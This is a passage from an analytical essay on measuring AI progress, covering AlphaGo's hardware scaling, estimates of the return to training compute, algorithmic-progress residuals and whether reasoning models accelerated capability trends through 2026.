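A month after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the result had to be adjusted for hardware, data and effort before anyone could say how surprising it was. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, against one or two for Facebook's rival program. (His lower figure for DeepMind came from a remark in a video and the upper one from the number of authors on the paper.) The team also gathered about 30 million positions from human games. Brundage thought this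 data might have contributed to AlphaGo's strength, though he hadn't checked what data other programs had used.

AlphaGo also generated some of its own training data, so a count of human games alone would miss one of its inputs. Silver and colleagues measured how much this data helped the network that estimates the winner. When they trained the network on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes, and its squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then had AlphaGo play itself and trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training positions.

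DeepMind measured the effect of hardware by running AlphaGo on different numbers of processors. The results are on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and equals roughly one amateur rank. Crazy Stone, among the strongest earlier programs, was rated 1929 on 32 ordinary processors (CPUs) and no graphics processors (GPUs), and Fan Hui was rated 2908.

| GPUs | CPUs | AlphaGo's Elo rating |
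|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

AlphaGo gained 987 Elo points from its smallest hardware setup to its largest, enough to take it from amateur to professional strength with the same algorithm. Each doubling of GPUs added about 236 points on average between one and eight GPUs, but only about 54 between eight and 280, even though the number of CPUs was also growing. Constantin surveyed the evidence in January 2017 and concluded that exponential growth in hardware had brought at most linear growth in Elo.

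The share of AlphaGo's lead that came from hardware depends on which version is the baseline. The version with 176 GPUs was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. The extra hardware accounts for 250 of those points, about a fifth, if the baseline is the version with eight GPUs, and for 959, almost four-fifths, if it is the version with one. Brundage preferred the one-GPU baseline and called that version's advantage over Crazy Stone slight. However, the advantage was 252 points, more than one amateur rank, and AlphaGo had only two seconds a move in these tests, while Crazy Stone's rating came from games with five seconds a move. Having only one GPU may also have limited AlphaGo's play, since adding a second raised its rating by 557 points. Four-fifths is therefore probably too high a share for hardware.

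Another test in the same paper casts doubt on any such division. Without its two neural networks, AlphaGo had no use for GPUs, and its rating was 1457, below Crazy Stone's. Adding the networks and eight GPUs raised the rating by 1,433 points, more than AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. The networks needed the GPUs to run fast enough for search, but the GPUs were useful only for running the networks, so Crazy Stone could not have closed the gap just by using DeepMind's machines.

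The trend itself was also faster than the "decade away" remark implied. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the improvement in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counted as one year off. Progress then slowed, but it picked up again shortly before AlphaGo's result became public, as other teams added neural networks to their programs. Facebook's program rose two or three amateur ranks in a few months. Brundage allowed that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the reported trend. But that trend came from small teams with modest data and hardware, and it wasn't obvious to him that AlphaGo had departed from a trend adjusted for team size, data and hardware. Nobody had built such an adjusted trend, so his argument was a reason to withhold judgement and didn't show that AlphaGo's lead had vanished.

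Brundage also used the hardware results to estimate AlphaGo's strength for its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Five minutes a move instead of two seconds gives the search 150 times as long, or about seven doublings. At 54 points per doubling, that would raise the largest version from 3168 to about 3560. He put Lee at around 3500. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March 2016, but DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime, so the win doesn't show that extra thinking time alone would have been enough.

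Eliezer Yudkowsky, however, has long argued that AI could advance very abruptly. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he says that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go performance. Its methods had incremental forerunners, but these did not form a smooth line on a graph of Go strength. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his wider view that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot. In a later exchange, published under the names Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano replies that Yudkowsky seems to overestimate AlphaGo's jump. He asks Yudkowsky to predict whether neural networks of this kind would produce a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

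Yudkowsky also points out that large investments tend to follow an exciting result, which persuades a company's board to commit $100 million to scaling up. He was writing about AI in general, but the point makes Brundage's adjustment harder to use in advance. Someone in 2014 with a perfect table of Elo against hardware would still have needed to know that Google would assign 20 people and hundreds of GPUs to a board game. Brundage reports that game-AI experts had agreed, about a year before AlphaGo, that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go, but they could not say when a company would make that effort. Adjusting for inputs can therefore make AlphaGo's algorithm less surprising, but it doesn't make DeepMind's decision to spend any easier to predict.

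## Work out the score the inputs predict

Once there is an estimate of how large a model's training run was, predicting its score takes one more number, the return to compute. A model whose run was *m* times the usual size, with algorithms ordinary for its date, should score

$$S_{\text{predicted}} = S_{\text{trend}} + \beta \ln m$$

Here S_trend is the value of the calendar trend on the release date. The trend already reflects the usual compute and algorithms for that date, so the calculation doesn't require the constant *c* or the absolute level of A.

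β still has to come from somewhere, and published results convert to anything from about 3 to 6.5 ECI points per e-fold of compute. (An e-fold is an increase by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. A doubling is 0.69 e-folds and a tenfold increase is 2.3.) Doubling a training run therefore buys between 2 and 4.5 points, depending on whose β one believes.

### Estimating the return within one family

Ho and colleagues first fitted their capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then measured the return to compute in three families of Meta models (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Within each family, where the recipe is fixed, they plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute and took the slope of the best-fitting line. The slopes averaged 0.168 of the paper's own capability units per e-fold of compute.

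The second step uses that slope to isolate the effect of algorithms. From each model's capability, they subtracted the slope, 0.168, times the logarithm of its training compute. The remainder is higher for models with better algorithms, and among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that rise by the slope and exponentiating gives the equivalent growth in compute, e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year, which is their central estimate of algorithmic progress.

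Converting the returns to ECI points requires two models that appear on both scales. The paper puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, while Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150 on the ECI. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points.

| Family | Return, paper's units | Return, ECI points per e-fold | Implied algorithmic progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4.3 | 5× |
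| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 20× |
| Average | 0.168 | 4.0 | 6× |

A lower return to compute implies faster algorithmic progress, because compute then accounts for less of the same historical improvement, leaving more to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Anyone can roughly repeat the Llama 3.1 estimate by hand. Meta trained all three sizes on the same data, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 115.4 points, the 70-billion model 125.5, and the 405-billion model 129.0. From smallest to largest, compute rises about 51-fold, or 3.9 e-folds, and the score rises 13.6 points, so the return is 3.5 points per e-fold.

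That figure is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the smallest model's score runs from 104 to 121. The return would be 6.3 if the true score were 104 and 1.9 if it were 121. The return also differs between the two steps, at 4.7 between the first two models and only 2.0 between the last two.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, suggest that the levelling off came from Meta making the models larger without giving them more data. The best use of a bigger compute budget is to increase both. They replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss with a good balance of size and data. A single slope for Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 then accounted for 95% of the variation in time horizon within each series, up from 91%. A curve that flattens slightly accounted for 97%, so returns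 may really be lower for the largest runs.

Their slope also gives a rough check on β from a different measure. The logarithm of the time horizon rises by 0.454 per e-fold of compute, which is about two-thirds of a doubling of the horizon. At five ECI points per doubling, that is 3.3 points per e-fold of compute. The check is only partly independent, since they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and Llama 3.1 is in both samples.

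### Why comparing all models gives a higher return

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a much higher figure. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI and give its elasticity with respect to compute as about 6.5. This means a model gains about 6.5 ECI points per e-fold increase in compute, or about 15 per tenfold increase. They credit the relationship to Ho and colleagues and to Epoch AI, but the number comes from fitting a line to ECI scores and compute across models in Epoch's data.

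Ho and colleagues got 0.22 from the same kind of fit, which converts to 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 5.7. The 6.5 figure is not from their paper, and part of the gap may come from changes in the index. The hand calculation for Llama 3.1 gave 3.5 points on the September scores, about a fifth more than the 2.9 from the paper's own units. If the whole scale stretched by the same proportion, 5.2 would become 6.3. One family is weak evidence for such a correction, but the difference is a good reason to estimate β on the same version of the index as the score under examination.

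Both figures are probably too high for predicting a single model's score. Newer models tend to have more compute and better algorithms, and a fit that includes only compute gives it credit for both. In the extreme case, where the two inputs vary only because both grow steadily with time, the fitted return is

$$\hat\beta = \beta\left(1+\frac{g_A}{g_C}\right)$$

With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a true return of 4 would look like 6.7. The real bias is smaller, because developers release large and small models at the same time. When Ho and colleagues added the release date to their fit, so that progress over time no longer counted towards compute, their results implied a return of about 0.12, or 2.9 ECI points. Including the date therefore nearly halves the estimated return, with much the same data.

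The calendar trend already includes the algorithmic progress made by the release date, so adding β ln *m* with an inflated β counts some of that progress twice.

The pace of the frontier provides another check. Cunningham and colleagues cite compute growth of four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic progress of threefold. With 4.5-fold growth in compute, a return of 6.5 predicts

$$6.5 \times (\ln 4.5 + \ln 3) \approx 17 \text{ points a year}$$

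The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, which at those growth rates requires a return of 5.4, or 5.2 if compute grows fivefold. A return of 4 would give only about 10 or 11 points a year, so the family average looks too low on this check.

Other reasons to think so are that the family estimates come from models trained mainly by pretraining, some of them on a fixed stock of data, and that developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning. But the yearly check depends on the threefold figure, which is uncertain. A central value of about 5, with a range from 3 to 6.5, seems reasonable. Anyone whose argument depends on the sign of a residual should show that the sign stays the same across that range.

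### A model six points above the trend

Suppose a new model scores 166 when the calendar trend predicts 160, and its developer used twice the usual training compute. At a return of 6.5, the doubling accounts for 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points, and leaves 1.5 unexplained. At a return of 4, it accounts for 2.8 points and leaves 3.2 unexplained. Explaining all six points would take about 2.5 times the usual compute at the higher return and 4.5 times at the lower one.

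If the compute estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the run was between the usual size and four times that.

| Return, points per e-fold | Residual if compute was usual | Residual at 2 × usual | Residual at 4 × usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 5.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| 6.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 |

The same model could be six points better than its inputs predict or three points worse. The corners of the table are less likely than the middle, of course, because they need two errors at once. If the errors are small and independent, the half-widths of their intervals combine approximately as

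$$\Delta_{\text{residual}}^2 \approx \Delta_S^2 + (\ln m)^2\,\Delta_\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\Delta_{\ln m}^2$$

If the return is 5.2 ± 1.3, its uncertainty adds 0.69 × 1.3, or 0.9 points, to the error. The factor-of-two uncertainty in compute adds 5.2 × 0.69, or 3.6 points. The score is uncertain too. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro extends about three points either side of its estimate. Combined in quadrature, these errors come to 4.8 points, so the residual is 2.4 ± 4.8.

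For a run only twice the usual size, the uncertainty about β is the smallest of the three. If the developer published the model's exact training compute, the interval would narrow from 4.8 points to about 3.1, and more benchmark results would then help most. For a run ten times the usual size, the same uncertainty about β contributes three points, as much as the uncertainty in the score.

This calculation treats the height of the trend line as known. It also ignores the error that can arise in the score because developers can tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues found that capability estimates from benchmarks on which major developers had published results were on average 0.12 units higher, or nearly three ECI points, than estimates from benchmarks on which they hadn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than the central residual in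 this example.

### When compute and algorithms grow together

β is very uncertain, and the long history of frontier scores isn't enough to estimate it. A straight line of scores against calendar time has only one slope, which depends on three unknown numbers: the return to compute and the growth rates of compute and algorithms. Each combination below produces a line that rises by exactly 14 points a year.

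| Return, points per e-fold | Algorithmic progress if compute grows 5× a year | Algorithmic progress if compute grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 25× | 83× |
| 4.0 | 6.6× | 22× |
| 5.2 | 3.0× | 9.8× |
| 6.5 | 1.7× | 5.7× |

The last column is plausible. Compute growth of 1.5-fold a year is close to the highest rate consistent with Epoch AI's figures for the typical record-setting model after GPT-4, even though compute for the largest runs grew much faster. Applying the largest runs' growth rate to the record-setting models would attribute to compute some points that came from algorithms, and the calendar line would fit perfectly either way.

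The difficulty is clearer in the period before reasoning models, when the frontier rose by 6 points a year. If the compute behind it had grown fivefold a year with a return of 4, algorithms would have become about 10% less efficient every year. With a return of 6.5, they would have lost half their efficiency every year. Both results are implausible. More likely, the compute behind the leading scores grew more slowly than the largest runs did, or the index understates the differences between those older models.

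Comparing models within a family avoids this problem. Comparing models with equal compute but different dates would also help, though Ho and colleagues found this very noisy. When they looked for later models that matched an earlier capability level with less compute, the yearly saving ranged from twofold to 400-fold, depending on the level. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would naively compound to a 5¹²-fold saving over a year, or about 244 million-fold.

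There may also be a causal reason why the inputs move together. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so progress depends on experimental compute, E:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\varphi}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent φ describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much adding compute speeds up the search. If E grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as E. One estimate for OpenAI puts this ratio at about 0.95. At that ratio, a developer that keeps experiments and training in fixed proportion would see algorithmic efficiency and training compute grow at almost the same rate, and no amount of data on its past models could separate their effects.

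In the six-point example, the predicted gain therefore depends on which compute doubled. If the developer only moved chips from other work into one large training run, the run gains 3.6 points at a return of 5.2. If the developer had instead doubled all its compute well beforehand, including compute for experiments, its algorithms would also have improved. The total gain would then approach 5.2 × 0.69 × 1.95, or 7 points, which is more than the lead.

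The 7 points, however, depend on the strong assumption that compute alone limits research. Whitfill and colleagues make it partly for simplicity, and it rules out any feedback in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. In an appendix they allow for human labour, with a weight of about two-thirds. The effect through experiments then shrinks to about a third of its size, and the company-wide doubling is worth about 4.7 points. An analyst can use either figure, but if it includes the effect through experiments, they shouldn't count faster algorithmic progress from the same experiments again as a separate explanation.

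### Algorithms that pay more in larger runs

Some real methods, like the one in Davidson's invented example, help more in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which inventions explained an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes the position of a word. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold over the older design, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9-fold because their effects overlapped.

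They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings depended on scale. The important comparison was between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. This difference meant that the LSTM fell further behind as performance improved. It needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a mediocre Transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. A Transformer without the component improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements saved about the same share of compute in small runs as in large ones.

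Their results, extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, give a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. In one sensitivity test, changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction gave totals of 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The small share from component improvements varies less in such tests than the total does. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and improvements in data.

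These findings mean that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year. But they are always twice as efficient as Transformers without mixture-of-experts, so by that comparison their rate of progress is zero.

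The effect of a scale-dependent method on an individual prediction depends on when the method appeared. β estimated from the Llama families already includes whatever advantage Transformers gain with size, so adding that advantage again would count it twice. Suppose developers have since adopted a method, not reflected in β, that makes a run of the usual size 1.5 times as efficient and a run twice that size twice as efficient. The calendar trend already includes the 1.5-fold gain, so doubling the run multiplies effective compute by 2 × 2/1.5, or 2.67, which is worth 5.1 points at a return of 5.2. In the six-point example, the residual falls from 2.4 to 0.9. An outsider who didn't know that the method's advantage grows with scale would see an extra 1.5 unexplained points and might mistake them for a secret breakthrough.

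Cunningham and colleagues caution that this history may reflect rapidly growing budgets, which could have led researchers to algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more from small runs, and might find them. That possibility affects forecasts of what would happen if compute growth changed, but it doesn't make C and A separable in the models already trained.

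### What the leftover contains

Most of the estimates of algorithmic progress used so far come from measuring how much capability has grown, subtracting the estimated contribution of compute and attributing the rest to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold a year this way, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by following the models that reach a given capability with the least compute. Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, since a follower can train on a stronger model's outputs, so this range isn't a good guide to a record-setting model.

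Ho doubts that algorithms explain most of the leftover. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to account for that. He thinks better data explains much of the gap, including text that other models have written for training, and that scale-dependent methods explain some of the rest. He also accepts Whitfill's criticism that his earlier work assumed every company had equally good methods on a given date. Without that assumption, progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of his papers estimated.

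Any residual can be rewritten as an algorithmic improvement. In the six-point example, a residual *r* corresponds to an efficiency gain of e^(r/β), where β is the return. At a return of 4, the residual of 3.2 points converts to algorithms 2.2 times as efficient as usual. At 6.5, the residual of 1.5 points converts to 1.3 times. These figures only restate the residual in different units, so they aren't evidence that the developer's methods improved. Better data, an underestimate of the training run's size, or tuning for benchmarks would produce the same number.

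Economists have had a similar argument about growth. Robert Solow (1957) calculated how much of the rise in American output per hour came from extra capital and attributed the remainder, seven-eighths of the total, to technical change. Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual estimate of algorithmic progress to this "Solow residual". Alwyn Young (1995), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, did the same calculation for East Asia and found that investment, education and a larger workforce accounted for nearly all of Singapore's growth. Paul Krugman had already used Young's earlier results in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) to argue that such growth would have to slow, because a country can't keep raising the share of its people who work. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002) replied in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* that if Singapore had accumulated so much capital without better technology,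 the return on capital should have fallen, but market data showed it holding steady. Using wages and returns on capital instead of quantities of labor and capital, he estimated that productivity had grown over two percentage points a year faster than the standard method showed, and he suspected that the national accounts overstated investment. Overestimating the size of a training run would likewise hide an algorithmic advance by making the residual too small.

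## Decide what a known algorithmic advance explains

Outsiders sometimes know about a new method because the developer describes it or anyone can inspect the model. They have less basis for subtracting its effect from the model's lead than they would for a large training run, because researchers have measured how much a larger run usually improves a model, but not how a new method will affect later progress. The method may be one of the improvements developers find every year, which the calendar trend already includes. It may improve one generation of models without changing the later pace. Or it may be the regime change itself, in which case knowing what caused the jump is no reason to expect the old trend to return.

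Four questions help to separate these cases:

1. Was an advance of this size due at the usual rate of algorithmic progress?
2. Can developers repeat the gain by scaling the method up?
3. Does the method raise the slope of the trend, or only its level?
4. Does it help with tasks that developers didn't train the model to do?

An ordinary advance arrives about when the existing trend predicts and continues that trend. A one-off gain arrives early and lifts capability above the trend, but more of the same method brings little further improvement. A method that changes the regime makes capability improve at a faster rate, usually because developers can keep scaling it. Whether the regime has changed for AI in general or only for certain skills depends on how far the gains extend beyond the method's training tasks.

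### How much was due anyway

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that leading companies frequently find algorithmic advances that yield compute savings of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and every once in a while tenfold. If efficiency grows threefold a year, these savings equal about two months, eight months and two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

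Only the excess over ordinary progress can put a model above the trend. Suppose a developer's last model was on the line, *t* years ago, and a method that multiplies efficiency by *k* is the only improvement since. The new model's lead from that method is

$$\beta\,(\ln k - g_A\,t)$$

If the return is five points per e-fold and the gap is six months, ordinary progress would bring a 1.7-fold saving in that time, so a twofold saving puts the model only 0.7 points above the trend line. A tenfold saving puts it 8.8 points above. An analyst who credited the twofold method with its full 3.5 points would double-count the 2.8 points already included in the trend.

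The calculation is rough because developers make other improvements in the same six months and don't list them all. Even a tenfold advance can be part of the usual rate if the field makes one every few years. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of a decade's efficiency gains to two changes, so gains can vary widely from year to year even when the average is steady.

### The reasoning models of 2024

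OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT series, then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. A similar comparison between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave a central estimate of tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. The reasoning versions probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

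Epoch AI's index scores can serve as a rough check. The full o1 scored 13.3 points more than the November 2024 GPT-4o, which is equivalent to a 14-fold increase in compute at five points per e-fold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than the previous Sonnet, equivalent to about a 4.5-fold increase. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, equivalent to about a 3.7-fold increase. The R1 gap probably understates the gain, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

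At threefold a year, ordinary algorithmic progress would take 14 to 29 months to produce gains of this size. The first reasoning models came out four months after GPT-4o, so an advance this large came sooner than expected at that rate.

Part of the gain came from compute used at answering time. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reasoning training and half to longer thinking, which made its output 10 to 20 times longer. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* plots the same model's mathematics scores against the number of tokens it wrote and finds a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in score takes more extra tokens than the last. The training made those extra tokens useful, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit, as with AlphaGo's networks and its GPUs.

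### Eight curves and two lines

A gain of this size could still have been a one-off. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a lasting acceleration on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from the WeirdML V2 programming benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace of progress |
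|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant throughout |
| Two separate lines | One level and pace for non-reasoning models, another for reasoning models |
| Line with at most one break | May change once, at a date chosen from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by a growing amount each year |
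| Hyperbola | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past scores better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the earliest models and measured its errors on the later ones, then added the next model and repeated the process. This is called expanding-window validation. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also removed data points to see whether the ranking depended on a few models.

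Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than that it settled at a new constant pace. The two-line fit also had an advantage because it used information about which models were reasoning models. That label groups together several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute at answering time.

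The September 2026 fit has slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI had slopes of about 15 and 8, with the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Fitting a line that can change slope but can't jump would tend to date the change too early. In the September fit, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the other, and the two meet in February 2024 if extended backwards.

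Suppose the reasoning models had brought only that five-point step. The frontier would have carried on at 6 points a year and reached about 148 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. Someone who had correctly explained o1's lead by its new method, and then gone back to the old slope, would have been 14 points too low less than two years later. The cause was public from the start, and it was still a regime change. (Whether Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was the same advance arriving late is a separate question.)

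### Reinforcement learning started small

The contrary view is that developers got these gains by scaling up a kind of training that had used very little compute, and can't keep doing so for long. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1 and released o3 four months later. That figure almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning training. The score rose from 142.7 to 147.1, which is under two points per e-fold of reasoning compute, well below the central estimate of five for training compute as a whole. The gain from reinforcement learning alone may have been even smaller, because o3 may have started from a newer base model.

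Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6×10²³ operations, a fifth of its pretraining compute. The largest training runs at the time exceeded 10²⁶. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would pass 10²⁶ in about nine months. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, which Epoch AI then put at fourfold a year. Suitable problems might also run out, since this kind of training needs many difficult tasks with answers that a computer can check.

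The slowdown could be large. Growing tenfold every four months means growing a thousandfold a year, or 6.9 e-folds, while fourfold a year is 1.4 e-folds. If growth in reinforcement learning produced all of the extra 8 points a year, and its return per e-fold stayed the same, the extra would shrink to 1.6 points and the frontier's slope would fall from 14 points a year to about 8.

Models would keep their gains after the speedup ended. *METR Time Horizons*, which forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make time horizons about ten times longer. The frontier would then run parallel to its old line at a higher level, so forecasters would be wrong whether they kept the faster slope or went back to the original line.

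### The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026

GPT-5, released in August 2025, comes about halfway through the reasoning models in Epoch AI's September data. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. If the rate had dropped to 8 points a year after GPT-5, the record in June would have been about 157, not 162.5.

No model beat Fable 5 in the next 12 weeks, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within two points. The trend line had risen to 165 by then. This could have been the start of a slowdown or an ordinary gap between records, and Claude Fable 5.2 was well above the line in November.

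Time horizons are less informative about 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that range in the spring. Evidence from shorter horizons was mixed. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought that, after o3, the horizon at 80% success had returned to its earlier slope. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, slightly above the trend at 50% success and on it or slightly below at 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the longest measured horizon, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster had already allowed for growth faster than the long-run trend, but soon considered the figure too low.

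A steady pace on the ECI doesn't prove that reinforcement learning kept improving models at its old rate, because another source of progress could have made up for a slowdown. Researchers can look for such a change by testing models without written reasoning, as *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did on 43 benchmarks. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled only about once a year since 2019. That fits the view that much of the acceleration since 2024 came from letting models reason at length.

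*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, two to four doublings beyond GPT-5.5's. The estimate is imprecise because many of the tests were too easy for Astra. Longer thinking can't explain the gain, because the tests don't allow it. Together with the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss after February 2026, the gain suggests that frontier models kept up their pace of improvement partly because of something new. If so, the forecasters may have been right about the limits of reinforcement learning but wrong about the trend.

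### Where reasoning helped, and where the measures may mislead

Reasoning training raised scores on most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Compared with their non-reasoning counterparts, reasoning models showed essentially no gain on about 10% of benchmarks and gained more than five percentage points on most of the rest. They gained most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, which gives a clear training signal. They gained little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. One exception is AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, on which o1 beat GPT-4.5.

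On WeirdML V2, the fourth measure in the April study, a single straight line gave the best forecast. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers haven't trained for. The benchmark also had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. The case for a new regime is therefore strong for those skills and much weaker for work that is hard to check automatically.

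Lewis (2026) suspects in *General capability* that a flaw shared by the measures produced some of the acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. These benchmarks also separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The ECI should correct for this because it estimates a slope for each benchmark, but the correction works only if every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve.

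METR's task set similarly joins two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly single short actions, and most of the others need a series of steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step task 60% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 90% of the time. The same improvement therefore adds four percentage points on single-step tasks and 30 on ten-step tasks. Lewis finds that progress on METR's tasks speeds up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration, as we would expect if this account is right.

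The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, for a largely overlapping group of models. The estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and sharper benchmarks may explain only part of the acceleration. They can't have created the whole gap between o1 and GPT-4o, because both models are on the same scale and came from the same company within months of each other. Benchmarks that suit reasoning models could still have widened that gap. Even if Lewis is right, anyone forecasting ECI scores should use the newer slope, because the old one no longer predicts them. But the ECI alone doesn't show that AI's abilities are growing more than twice as fast.

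### DeepSeek-V3 and the falling cost of training

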